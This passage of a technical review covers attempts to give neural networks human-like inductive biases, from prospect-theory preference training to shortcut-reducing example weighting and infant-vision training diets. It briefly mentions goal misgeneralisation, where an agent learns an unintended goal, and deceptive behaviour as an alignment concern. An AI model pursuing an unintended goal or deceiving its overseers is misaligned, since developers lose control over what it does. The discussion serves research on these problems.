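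$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^\gamma}{\left(a^\gamma + (1-a)^\gamma\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where γ is below 1 for most people. With γ = 0.6, a 1% chance counts as about 6%, and a 90% chance as about 70%.

Ethayarajh and colleagues first applied prospect theory to preference training in *KTO* (2024). They modelled people's greater sensitivity to losses but not their misjudging of probabilities, reasoning that people never see the full range of answers a language model might give. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh added the misjudging of probabilities in *Humanline* (2025). They assume that people misjudge the probability of a model's outputs in the same way as they misjudge probabilities in gambles for money, and list this assumption as a limitation.

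They wanted to explain why online training, in which a model keeps generating new answers and getting feedback on them, usually works better than cheaper offline training on a fixed set of answers. They argue that a model's own current answers are closer to what people think it is likely to produce. They also prove that clipping is a special case of sampling with the human distortion. Popular online methods use clipping to keep training stable by limiting how far it can change the probability of each word or word fragment.

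Liu and colleagues then changed offline training in two ways. They regularly updated the reference copy of the model, against which preference training measures the model's progress. They also clipped the ratio between the two models' probabilities to a range of 0.22 to 4.48 before calculating the loss. With both changes, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model followed instructions as well after offline training as after online training. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human* reports a win rate of roughly 25% against GPT-4 Turbo, up from just over 15% with ordinary offline training. On mathematics problems, a smaller model matched the accuracy of online training (59.3%) while generating new answers only one sixty-fourth as often. Ethayarajh told Chicago Booth that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, later combined this method with online training.

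These are gains in quality and efficiency. Liu and colleagues tested instruction-following and mathematics, but they did not use test data in which a correlation from training no longer held. The method has no obvious way to reduce reliance on spurious features. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, clipping limits how far each step can move the model towards long answers, but it limits steps towards better answers in the same way.

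The role of the human bias is also uncertain. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference copy, and without those updates the model did no better than with ordinary offline training. Liu and colleagues justify the updates by saying that the standard for judging a model should change as the model does, which has little to do with misjudging probabilities. They also prove that clipping is mathematically linked to the human distortion, but clipping may work simply because it keeps training stable.

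### Hopes for human-like goals

Some AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, hope that human-like biases could also reduce goal misgeneralisation. In such cases, like that of the agent that ran past the coin, two goals are consistent with the training, and the agent's inductive bias determines which one it learns. An agent with human inductive biases might choose the goal that a person would have chosen.

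In her literature review *Understanding and Aligning a Human-like Inductive Bias with Cognitive Science* (2023), Claire Short describes her intuition that a model with human-like biases will generalise to other tasks in human-like ways, while one with machine-like biases will generalise in machine-like ways. She writes that she is unsure how this would directly help to solve an alignment problem, or which biases a model would need to generalise goals better. Developers would also have to leave out human biases that are prejudiced or otherwise harmful.

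Few researchers work on this agenda. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which lists it as *Human inductive biases*, estimates that it occupies the equivalent of four full-time researchers. The estimate for the main approach at AI companies, which is to adjust models by training on their outputs, is more than 500. The reviewers aren't specialists in most of technical AI safety and spent only about two hours on each entry. The idea behind the agenda is that people learn trust, honesty and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), and that researchers who understood how might be able to get AI systems to learn them too.

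One attempt to find out was the Human Inductive Bias Project, led by Chris Pang. It looked for connections between learning in brains and in deep networks, starting from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how living things perceive and act. ARIA, a British government research funder, lists the project in *Mathematics for Safe AI* as one of 15 that it gave grants of up to £500,000 each. According to the forum post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, part of the motivation was that future AI systems might learn continuously from experience, as people do, and that developers might then have to align them by interacting with them, much as parents raise children. In about September 2026, Pang wrote on the project's page on the funding site Manifund, *Investigating intersection between mathematical models of human and machine learning*,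 that the project was complete and that ARIA had the final outputs. The update doesn't describe any findings.

Even if researchers could copy human inductive biases, the result might not be safe. Arb Research includes "Humanlike minds/goals are not necessarily safe" among the standard alignment problems. People share most of their inductive biases, yet some still grow up to be dishonest or cruel. People's values also depend on upbringing and innate drives, which a network wouldn't get from a human preference for shape or simple rules.

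Gigerenzer's account gives another reason for doubt. If human biases work well because they suit the conditions in which people evolved and live, they may work badly for a system that can copy itself, read millions of documents and act in many places at once. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks which training methods and architectures most strongly favour helpful over deceptive behaviour. A bias that had this effect would be useful whether or not people have it.

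## Training networks to distrust easy answers

Fabi and Hagendorff want networks to favour simple rules, as people do, but Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) recommend nearly the opposite in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*. They argue that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, an assumption they call the too-good-to-be-true prior, so developers should be suspicious when a very simple network seems to have found one. The ability to recognise a horse took millions of years to evolve and decades to engineer, so a rule like "green means horse" probably works only in the places where the training photographs were taken.

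Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation among those that fit the evidence equally well. In a dataset where cows appear only on grass and camels only on sand, Occam's razor favours classifying images by the ground if that is simpler than classifying them by the animal. The too-good-to-be-true prior makes the ground-based rule less probable because it is a simple solution to a hard problem. Dagaev and colleagues still think Occam's razor is sensible in general, and they don't recommend complexity for its own sake.

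The too-good-to-be-true prior is better described as an engineering assumption that resembles a human attitude, the wariness people are advised to show toward suspicious offers. Dagaev and colleagues work in psychology and neuroscience, but they argue for the prior from evolution and engineering and report no experiment with people. People also don't reliably show this caution. When Rubruck and colleagues had people sort cartoon bugs, many kept to a simple rule despite its exceptions.

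### A small network as a warning signal

Dagaev and colleagues first used the prior to detect shortcuts. They gave each handwritten digit its own typical colour, then trained a softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, and ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, on the coloured digits.

| Network | Trained and tested on plain digits | Trained and tested on coloured digits | Trained on coloured digits, tested on plain ones |
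|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 90.8% | 97.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-56 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 38.4% |

ResNet-56's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 38.4% when the colour cue was removed. Its score on the in-distribution test alone did not reveal this weakness, but the softmax regression, a much smaller network, scored within three points of it on that test. Dagaev and colleagues treat such a small gap as a warning that both networks may be using a shortcut.

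The warning is hard to recognise when the task is easy. The gap on plain digits was only nine points, and a developer who had only coloured digits wouldn't know what gap to expect. The result was clearer in a second test, for which Dagaev and colleagues repainted photographs from 200 classes, using a different style for each class. A tiny network classified 70% of the repainted photographs correctly, but only 8.5% when the same design was trained on ordinary photographs.

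With coloured digits, the larger network lost more accuracy than the smaller one. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports a similar result for a widely used collection of real and fake news, in which the publisher's style predicts the label. A pretrained transformer ranked articles almost perfectly on an in-distribution test. When style stopped predicting the label, the transformer lost 2.5 times as much average precision (a measure of ranking quality) as a linear model. No publisher in the collection had both real and fake articles, so recognising the publisher worked at least as well on the training data as checking facts.

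A larger network can help when the data favour the core feature. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) used an artificial task in which a complex core feature allowed perfect accuracy. Larger networks relied less on spurious features in this task, and networks of a fixed size relied on them more as the task became more complex. This supports using a small network to detect shortcuts, since it is more likely to rely on them.

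### Turning suspicion into weights

Dagaev and colleagues also used a small network to guide the training of a large one. They first train the small network on the whole training set in the ordinary way. Each example then gets a weight equal to the probability that the small network assigns to wrong labels:

$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The large network trains on small batches of examples. Within each batch *B*, the weights are divided by their sum, and the loss is the weighted average of the losses $\ell_i$ on the individual examples:

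$$L_B = \sum_{i \in B} \tilde w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in B} w_j}$$

Suppose a batch has four images, and the large network has already begun to use the ground (the figures are invented):

| Image | Small network's probability for the correct label | Weight | Weight after normalising | Large network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.2 |
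| Camel on sand | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.2 |
| Camel by a grey wall | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.360 | 0.7 |
| Cow on sand | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.600 | 2.0 |

In ordinary training, each image has a weight of 0.25, and the cow on sand accounts for 65% of the batch's loss. With the new weights, it accounts for 82%. The share of the loss from the two images that fit the shortcut falls from 13% to less than 1%.

Cross-entropy already reduces the influence of examples that a network gets right. The example weights apply this reduction from the first step, before the large network has learned the shortcut. Some networks may overcome the shortcut without them. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) studied small transformers on artificial data in which 90% of the examples fit a shortcut. Once a network had mastered the shortcut, the exceptions dominated its training. Two-layer networks could then learn the true rule,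 while in one-layer networks the rule and the shortcut competed for the same parameters.

### Planted shortcuts in 45 pairs of classes

To test the method, Dagaev and colleagues trained networks to distinguish every pair of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. They planted a shortcut in 30% of the training images in each class. The local shortcut was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, like a marker on an X-ray. The global shortcut was faint noise with a fixed pattern for each class, similar to a distortion in a camera lens. The small network had one convolutional layer with four filters and no nonlinear units, so it was in effect a linear classifier.

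They compared ordinary training with training on weights from the small network. As a control, they also took weights from a network as large as the one they were training. The pattern was the same for both shortcuts and for two designs of large network:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Weights from a small network | Weights from a large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut indicates the wrong class | low accuracy | large gain | smaller gain |
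| No shortcut | high accuracy | little loss | larger loss |
| Shortcut indicates the right class | very high accuracy | small loss | larger loss |

With weights from the small network, accuracy was similarly high on all three sets, as one would expect if the large network had largely stopped using the shortcut.

Dagaev and colleagues then tried to tell from an image's weight alone whether it contained the shortcut. Using weights from the small network, they were right 91.5% of the time for the local shortcut and 90.4% for the global one. Using weights from the large network, they were right about 70% of the time, which is no better than always answering "no shortcut", because 70% of the images had none.

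A large network learns to classify typical images confidently whether or not they contain a shortcut, so the weights it gives images can't separate the two kinds. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021), the shortcut-free images with the lowest weights were usually the most typical members of their class. Reducing their influence removes useful training material, which may be why accuracy fell even on images without a shortcut.

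To compare the 45 pairs, Dagaev and colleagues added the gain on misleading images to the change on shortcut-free images, both in log odds. For example, if accuracy rose from 60% to 85% on the misleading images and fell from 95% to 94% on the shortcut-free ones, the overall benefit would be 1.33 − 0.19 = 1.14. The benefit was positive for almost every pair with the small network's weights and often negative with the large network's.

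This is direct evidence that the large network relied less on a spurious feature, and the method used no group labels. But the test was easier than Waterbirds, because each pair had about 6,300 training images without any shortcut, and the network could learn the core features from those.

### Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice

Other researchers were developing similar methods at about the same time. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trained two networks together, deliberately making one rely on the shortcut. This biased network's loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with cross-entropy, this loss multiplies each example's influence by $p^q$, which shifts training toward examples the network already classifies easily. With *q* = 0.7, an example with a *p* of 0.9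 keeps 93% of its influence, while one with a *p* of 0.1 keeps only 20%.

The main network trains with cross-entropy, and each example has the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_M}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's loss on the example and $\ell_M$ the main network's. If these are 3 and 1, the weight is 0.75. In one test, 99.5% of the training digits had the colour that matched their label. On test digits with evenly mixed colours, Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%.

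The special loss was essential. When 99% of the colours matched, the full method reached 74.0% accuracy. Replacing the biased network with an ordinarily trained one reduced this to 49.9%, about the same as ordinary training alone (50.3%). This agrees with Dagaev and colleagues' finding that an unrestricted large network sets poor weights.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) restricted the guiding network by stopping its training early. They collected the training examples it misclassified, then trained a new network on a dataset that repeated those examples many times. The table gives worst-group accuracy for settings chosen by either worst-group or average accuracy on the validation set.

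| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | – | 47.2% | – |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | – | 88.9% | – |

Neither method needs group labels for the training images, but the gains depended on having group labels for the validation images. A small validation set was enough for Just Train Twice, which still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images.

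The misclassified images also included many that the shortcut would have classified correctly. On Waterbirds, about half were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Waterbirds on land, which are exceptions to the shortcut, made up only 19.1% of the misclassified set, although it included 87.5% of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network missed the waterbirds on water because waterbirds are rare in the training data. Removing these images from the set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so some of the method's benefit seems to come from giving a rare label more weight.

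### Scoring the shortcut and the core feature separately

An image of an unusual bird on its usual background can be easy to classify for a network that uses the background, even though the bird itself is hard to recognise. Because a single difficulty score doesn't show this, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) gives every image two scores.

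One method first trains a network with increasing weight on the images with the lowest loss, so that it learns the shortcut. It then freezes that network and trains a second one to supply what the first one's predictions lack. The method scores each image by its average loss during training, which takes little compute and estimates how much a network has to memorise the image. The first network's losses measure the difficulty of the spurious feature, and the second network's losses measure that of the core feature.

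Fazla and Hashemi use the scores to select 10% of the training images. They start with images on which the shortcut works badly, then add images on which it works well, covering a range of core difficulty. On Waterbirds, training an ordinary network on this subset instead of all the images raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%. On coloured digits, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6% to 83.4%.

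The method reportedly uses no group labels for training or validation, which makes its Waterbirds result impressive. But the subset's size suits this dataset. The subset contains about 480 images, so if the selection found all 240 exceptions, they would make up half of it.

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) applies weighting to language models. It reduces the weight of training examples based partly on whether learning from them would also improve reasoning on a validation set. This method relies less on the assumption that easy examples are suspect, but it needs validation problems that the shortcut can't solve.

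### Easy core features and hard shortcuts

Dagaev and colleagues' method can give little weight to useful training examples when the core feature is easy to learn. Their softmax regression classified 90.8% of plain digits correctly without colour cues, so using it to set the weights would give many of those digits little influence on training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the method helped less with easy pairs such as frogs and ships, possibly because the small network had learned something about the animals and ships themselves. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that no simple procedure guarantees a small network of the right size.

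These methods also assume that all shortcuts are simple. A shortcut that is harder to learn than the core feature may do little harm. When Nam and colleagues made colour the label and the digit the spurious feature, accuracy on evenly mixed images was 99.97%. The greater risk is a shortcut that is too hard for the small network to learn but still easier for the large network than the core feature, because examples with that shortcut would keep their weight. The faint traces that individual scanning machines leave in their images might be such a shortcut.

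Methods that stop training early need the network to learn the shortcut first. Fazla and Hashemi prove that this happens in a simplified model of very wide networks if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where α is the share of examples that fit the shortcut, and $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. If 95% of examples fit, the spurious feature has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. If 75% fit, it has to be twice as strong. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks don't always learn the two features in separate phases, which limits any method that uses early mistakes to find the exceptions.

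### Wrong labels

If someone mislabels a cow on grass as a camel, a small network might give "camel" a probability of 2%. The image's weight would then be 0.98, higher than the genuine exception's in the worked batch. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, added wrong labels to training data and found that both Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice came to perform worse than ordinary training as the errors increased.

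In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023) gave random labels to 1% of a set of coloured digits. Learning from Failure's accuracy dropped to 63.9%, while Just Train Twice (99.3%) did as well as ordinary training (99.2%). This result for Just Train Twice is compatible with Ahn and Yun's, because Duboudin and colleagues tested on digits with the same colours as in training, whereas Ahn and Yun measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Duboudin and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of labels in common image datasets are wrong. At that rate, a training set the size of Waterbirds would have about 160 mislabelled images, nearly three times the number of waterbirds on land.

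Ahn and Yun's remedy is to train a biased network and give more weight to images on which its prediction is uncertain, regardless of their labels. The network still confidently classifies a mislabelled image of a cow on grass as a cow, so the image gets little weight. With 1% exceptions and 10% wrong labels, accuracy on coloured digits rose from 39.2% to 91.8%. The method depends on exceptions making the biased network uncertain, so it would miss an image of a cow on sand that the network confidently classifies as a camel.

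### Shortcuts in every example

Weighting examples can't help when the shortcut works equally well on all of them. If the small network gives every correct label a probability of 0.98, every weight is 0.02. In a batch of four, normalising turns each weight into 0.25, which is the same as training without weighting.

Duboudin and colleagues tested the case where the shortcut has no exceptions in the training data by giving every training digit the colour of its class. All the test digits had the same colour, so only their shapes could identify them. Ordinary training reached 18.8% accuracy, Just Train Twice 12.5% and Learning from Failure 9.8%, where guessing would give about 10%. Nam and colleagues had stated that their method, Learning from Failure, assumes some exceptions exist.

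Duboudin and colleagues' own method targets easily learned features instead of whole examples, an approach that Dagaev and colleagues also suggest. An image generator alters each training image so that a classifier can no longer tell its class, while keeping as much of the rest as possible. The classifier trains on both the original and the altered images, so it has to learn other features as well. This raised accuracy on the digits to 97.3%. On CIFAR-10 images in which a small patch gave away the class, accuracy reached 78.9% when the cue was the patch's colour and 75.6% when it was the patch's position, compared with about 10% for ordinary training.

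The gain was much smaller on photographs of six activities, such as climbing, in which the background usually reveals the activity. Accuracy on unusual backgrounds was 54.4%, compared with 49.1% for ordinary training and 54.3% for Learning from Failure.

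## Training on images that follow human visual development

Duboudin and colleagues' image generator has to identify which feature predicts the class. A simpler approach changes every training image in a similar way, so that features people mostly ignore become uninformative or hard to see, without searching for a shortcut. Researchers have painted over textures, fixed a network's first layer to imitate the visual cortex, and trained networks on images as a newborn would see them. These methods don't need group labels or a list of known shortcuts, so they would be valuable if they greatly reduced reliance on spurious features. However, most of the studies measured shape bias or accuracy on damaged images instead.

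### Repainted photographs

After their cue-conflict test showed that networks relied on texture, Geirhos and colleagues tried to correct this. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur kept its outline but lost the texture of its fur. Because the style had nothing to do with the label, texture no longer predicted the label. The network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% when they trained and tested it on repainted ones.

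Training on the repainted images alone gave a ResNet-50 its shape bias of 81%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. A network trained on both kinds of image, and then again on ordinary photographs, reached 76.7%. It was also better at detecting objects in another dataset, scoring 75.1 against the standard network's 70.7. The network trained only on repainted images scored 70.6, so a strong shape bias alone didn't improve detection.

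Geirhos and colleagues also tested the networks on a benchmark of photographs degraded by 15 kinds of noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage. Training on both ordinary and repainted images reduced the error score from 76.7 to 69.3, although the networks had never seen such damage. The researchers credited the shape-based representation, reasoning that noise, rain and snow easily distort textures but leave an object's shape fairly stable. However, the network trained only on repainted images did worse than the standard one on blurred photographs, perhaps because paintings contain many sharp edges.

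### Planted pixels and fixed filters

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, planted a cue in the CIFAR-10 photographs to measure directly whether a network relies on a spurious feature, which damaged photographs don't reveal. In one version, the cue was a single pixel with a typical position and colour for each class. In another, it was a scattering of black and white dots whose density depended on the class. In a third, it was faint noise that shifted the brightness by a different amount for each class.

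A VGG-16 and a 101-layer ResNet were almost perfect on test images with the right cue. When the images had another class's pixel or dots, accuracy fell to chance or below, because the networks chose the class that the cue belonged to. Without any cue, they were mostly close to chance. The networks had learned to classify enlarged photographs by one pixel out of 50,176, and several standard methods against overfitting made no difference.

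Learning to recognize objects didn't stop the VGG-16 from relying on the pixel either. When only three of the ten classes had the pixel, the network learned the other seven from the photographs with nearly 90% accuracy, but it scored below chance on the three when the pixel was missing. In another experiment, the network learned all ten classes from clean images and then trained on images with the pixel. Its accuracy on images with the wrong pixel fell from almost 90% to 0%. Even a pixel that appeared in only 90% of the training images lowered accuracy on clean images from about 90% to 70%.

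Malhotra and colleagues then replaced the VGG-16's first layer with 64 Gabor filters, a standard model of cells in the early visual cortex. Training could not change these filters. Each one responds to stripes of a certain width and direction within a small patch of the image. In its real form, it is

$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x_\theta^2 + \gamma^2 y_\theta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x_\theta}{\lambda} + \varphi\right)$$

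where $x_\theta$ and $y_\theta$ are coordinates rotated by the filter's angle θ, λ is the width of one cycle of stripes, φ shifts the stripes, and σ and γ set the size and shape of the patch. With a λ of 5 pixels and a medium bandwidth, σ is about 2.1 pixels. An edge several pixels long produces a much stronger response in such a filter than a single odd pixel does.

When the stripes were at least four or five pixels wide, the dots and the single pixel had almost no effect on accuracy, whether the cue was right, wrong or absent. The faint noise still had some effect, but much less than before. The filters therefore reduced the network's reliance on a spurious feature without anyone having to specify where the pixel was.

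Accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images fell sharply, from around 95% to 70%. Some of the drop came from converting the images to greyscale, which also weakened the cue by removing the pixel's colour. Malhotra and colleagues don't claim that their network relied on shape, and they point out that a larger cue would pass through the filters. The filters might help with fine sensor noise, but not with a ruler beside a skin lesion.

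### From newborn to adult vision

An infant's visual limits fade with age, unlike those a fixed filter imposes on a network. Some researchers think these early limits are useful because a baby who can't make out details has to learn from the overall arrangement of a face or an object. People born with cataracts can have lasting trouble perceiving such arrangements, even after surgery to remove the cataracts.

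Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, applied this idea to training networks. They collected measurements of human acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from birth to age 25 and fitted smooth curves to them. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, represents an age, and a program degrades the images to match human vision at that age.

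Low acuity becomes blur. For an image *w* pixels wide and an acuity of *x*, the width of the blur in pixels is

$$\sigma = 4 \cdot \frac{20/600}{x} \cdot \frac{w}{100}$$

A newborn's acuity is roughly 20/600, which means they have to be 20 feet away to see what an adult with normal vision sees from 600 feet. At this acuity, an image 224 pixels wide gets a blur of 9.0 pixels. The blur falls to 0.9 pixels at 20/60 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.

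Low contrast sensitivity becomes a threshold. The program splits the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and deletes every pattern with a power below

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern, *t* is the age in months, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ (unrelated to the λ of the Gabor filters) control how strict the threshold is at birth and how fast it falls. With a β of 0.0001 and a sensitivity of 0, a pattern is kept if it has at least a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. At a sensitivity of 1, no patterns are deleted.

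The program simulates low colour sensitivity by mixing the colour image with a greyscale copy, $I_t = (1-S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$. The share of colour, $S_t$, rises from 0 to 1 with age.

Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on a small dataset and chose three. In the strong version (DVD-S), one epoch represents one month, so the first year of life lasts 12 epochs. That year lasts 6 epochs in the balanced version (DVD-B) and 3 in the mild version (DVD-P). They then trained ResNet-50 networks on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

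| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ecoset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% | 63.0% |
| Mild diet | 70% | 65.0% |
| Balanced diet | 83% | 58.7% |
| Strong diet | 90% | graph only |

For comparison, adults score about 96% and children aged four to six about 88%. The mild diet doubled the shape bias and slightly improved accuracy, while the balanced diet lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Training on ImageNet produced a similar pattern, and the balanced diet also raised shape bias in eight other network designs.

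The cue-conflict score isn't an entirely independent test, because Lu and colleagues used it to choose the settings. But they didn't adjust the settings again for the larger datasets or the other designs, so a lucky choice can't explain much of the gain. In all their training, they also avoided very small crops, which Hermann and colleagues had found to reduce shape bias.

### Contrast, blur and the order of images

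Earlier attempts to imitate infant vision focused on blur. Lu and colleagues trained networks with different parts of the balanced diet and found that contrast mattered far more than blur.

| Parts of the diet | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Contrast alone accounted for about three quarters of the gain. They trained only one network for each combination, so the small difference between the second and third rows means little. Their explanation is that blur removes fine patterns but keeps all the coarse ones, including weak ones that look more like faint texture. Strong coarse patterns carry most of an object's overall structure. The threshold removes weak patterns at every scale.

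The benefit could also come from training on degraded images in any order, as in ordinary data augmentation. To test this, Lu and colleagues shuffled the ages, giving the network the same levels of degradation in random order. Over three runs, the network trained in the natural order had a higher shape bias from a simulated age of 20 months onward.

Two other groups have tested related diets, though neither repeated this one exactly. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) used blur alone. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with strong blur for 13 epochs, weaker blur for 27 and sharp images for 160. To stop the network from forgetting what it had learned, they kept mixing in some images at earlier blur levels.

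| Training | Error on clean images | Error on damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Blurred to sharp, with earlier blur mixed in | 6.6% | 17.6% |
| A fifth of images blurred throughout | 6.2% | 18.0% |
| Sharp to blurred | 15.0% | 36.0% |
| Blurred to sharp, with nothing mixed in | 20.2% | 23.5% |

The developmental order may have contributed nothing, although Raj and colleagues see an advantage in it. A constant share of blurred images achieved 94% of the improvement. By their formula, the mixing leaves 20% of images blurred in the long final stage, so the second and third rows describe quite similar training. The two rows differ by 0.4 points, and in another set of runs the same curriculum had an average error of 18.8%.

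In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that order had a larger effect. They trained networks without labels on video from a camera worn on a child's head. For the first 30% of training, the images went from blurred to sharp and from nearly grey to full colour. The networks also learned to represent neighbouring frames similarly, since these usually show the same object. On damaged images from the same video collection, the natural order gave error scores 5 to 20 points lower than a shuffled order in all four set-ups. The value of the order remains unsettled because the studies differ so much in design and results.

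### Shapes hidden in scenes

Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 images in which the parts of a scene form the shape of something else, such as a guitar hidden in a forest. There are 16 shapes and 11 scenes. Shape recall is the share of images for which the network identifies the hidden shape, and scene recall is the share for which it identifies the scene. These networks had been trained on ImageNet.

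| Network | Shape recall | Scene recall |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% | about 60% |
| ResNet-50, repainted images | 14.3% | about 60% |
| ResNet-50, mild diet | 16.4% | 46.3% |
| ResNet-50, strong diet | 36.2% | 20.1% |

The strong diet quadrupled shape recall and cut reliance on the scene by two thirds. The network still failed to identify most of the shapes, and for 44% of images it identified neither the shape nor the scene. Training on the repainted images gave a network a high score on the cue-conflict test but helped little on this one, which is more evidence that the cue-conflict score doesn't measure recognition of overall form.

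The strong diet also beat the commercial models in the comparison. GPT-4o had a shape recall of 15.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2% and Llama 4 Scout, whose parameters are public, 12.5%. All three came out in 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models. The comparison also wasn't quite fair. Lu and colleagues write that they told the models to spot the shape, but in the prompt they print, they ask only for the best of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, and "forest" or its nearest equivalent is a reasonable answer to that.

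Cai and colleagues' results on shape were much weaker. The table compares standard training with their full diet. SimCLR and DINO are methods of learning without labels. Lower corruption scores are better.

| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy on silhouettes | Corruption error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 19.8% → 29.1% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 86.9 → 79.0 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 41.1% → 45.1% | 54.4% → 41.1% | 85.7 → 77.1 |
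| DINO, transformer | 19.1% → 19.2% | 51.1% → 62.2% | 79.6 → 76.0 |
| DINO, ResNet | 19.3% → 24.0% | 46.7% → 46.7% | 91.8 → 80.4 |

Cai and colleagues describe this as a strong preference for shape, but one network barely changed and none reached a shape bias of 50%. On silhouettes, one network improved, one got worse and two stayed the same. The shape tests used only three categories, so guessing would give 33% accuracy on the silhouettes. Cai and colleagues' training diet had no contrast threshold, the part that mattered most in Lu and colleagues' study, which may explain why shape bias rose so little.

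Silhouettes would be a good test for Lu and colleagues' networks too, because the networks in Kato and He's study consistently did worse than people on them.

### Does a preference for shape make networks robust?

Lu and colleagues found that their networks also classified damaged images more accurately. The balanced diet roughly doubled accuracy on images with severe noise, blur or bad weather, and tripled or quadrupled it for some kinds of digital damage. Accuracy rose from 11% to 39% under one kind of adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to an image calculated to mislead the network. Networks trained on stronger diets usually had more shape bias and were more robust. Lu and colleagues, like Geirhos and colleagues, attribute the robustness to the use of shape.

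In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by raising shape bias in another way. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and on edge maps, which are outlines of those photographs without the texture. In one variant, they also randomly shifted and rescaled the network's internal signals to make textures less reliable. They counted how often each network classified 400 cue-conflict images by shape.

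| Training | Shape answers out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 63 |
| Repainted images, then also photographs | 144 |
| Edge maps, then also photographs | 155 |
| The same, with internal signals randomised | 193 |

Mummadi and colleagues found that training on edge maps raised shape bias at least as much as training on repainted images, with the same accuracy on clean photographs. But only the repainted images made the network considerably more robust to image damage. Their most robust network was trained on edge maps that they had repainted and then blended with the original photographs. Blending restored the texture, and shape bias fell sharply. They conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the shape bias is a by-product.

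This is good evidence against the simple causal claim, at least for networks of this kind. Hermann and colleagues also found that their strongest changes to the training images raised shape bias without improving accuracy on sketches. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) treats the claim as only a hypothesis. Burgert and colleagues cite Mummadi and colleagues' explanation alongside Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that neither bias reliably predicts generalisation.

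Performance on blurred images gives another reason for doubt. The network trained on repainted images, with a shape bias of 81%, is unusually bad at recognising blurred photographs, while the network trained on the balanced diet, with a shape bias of 83%, recognises them about as well as people do. The obvious difference is that the first trained on images full of sharp edges and the second on blurred ones. Cai and colleagues' networks also became more robust to damage with only small changes in shape bias.

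Shape bias could still contribute to the robustness of Lu and colleagues' networks. In their experiments, the contrast threshold was the main source of both shape bias and robustness. It may have produced them separately, by training the network to classify images without weak patterns, which noise also obscures.

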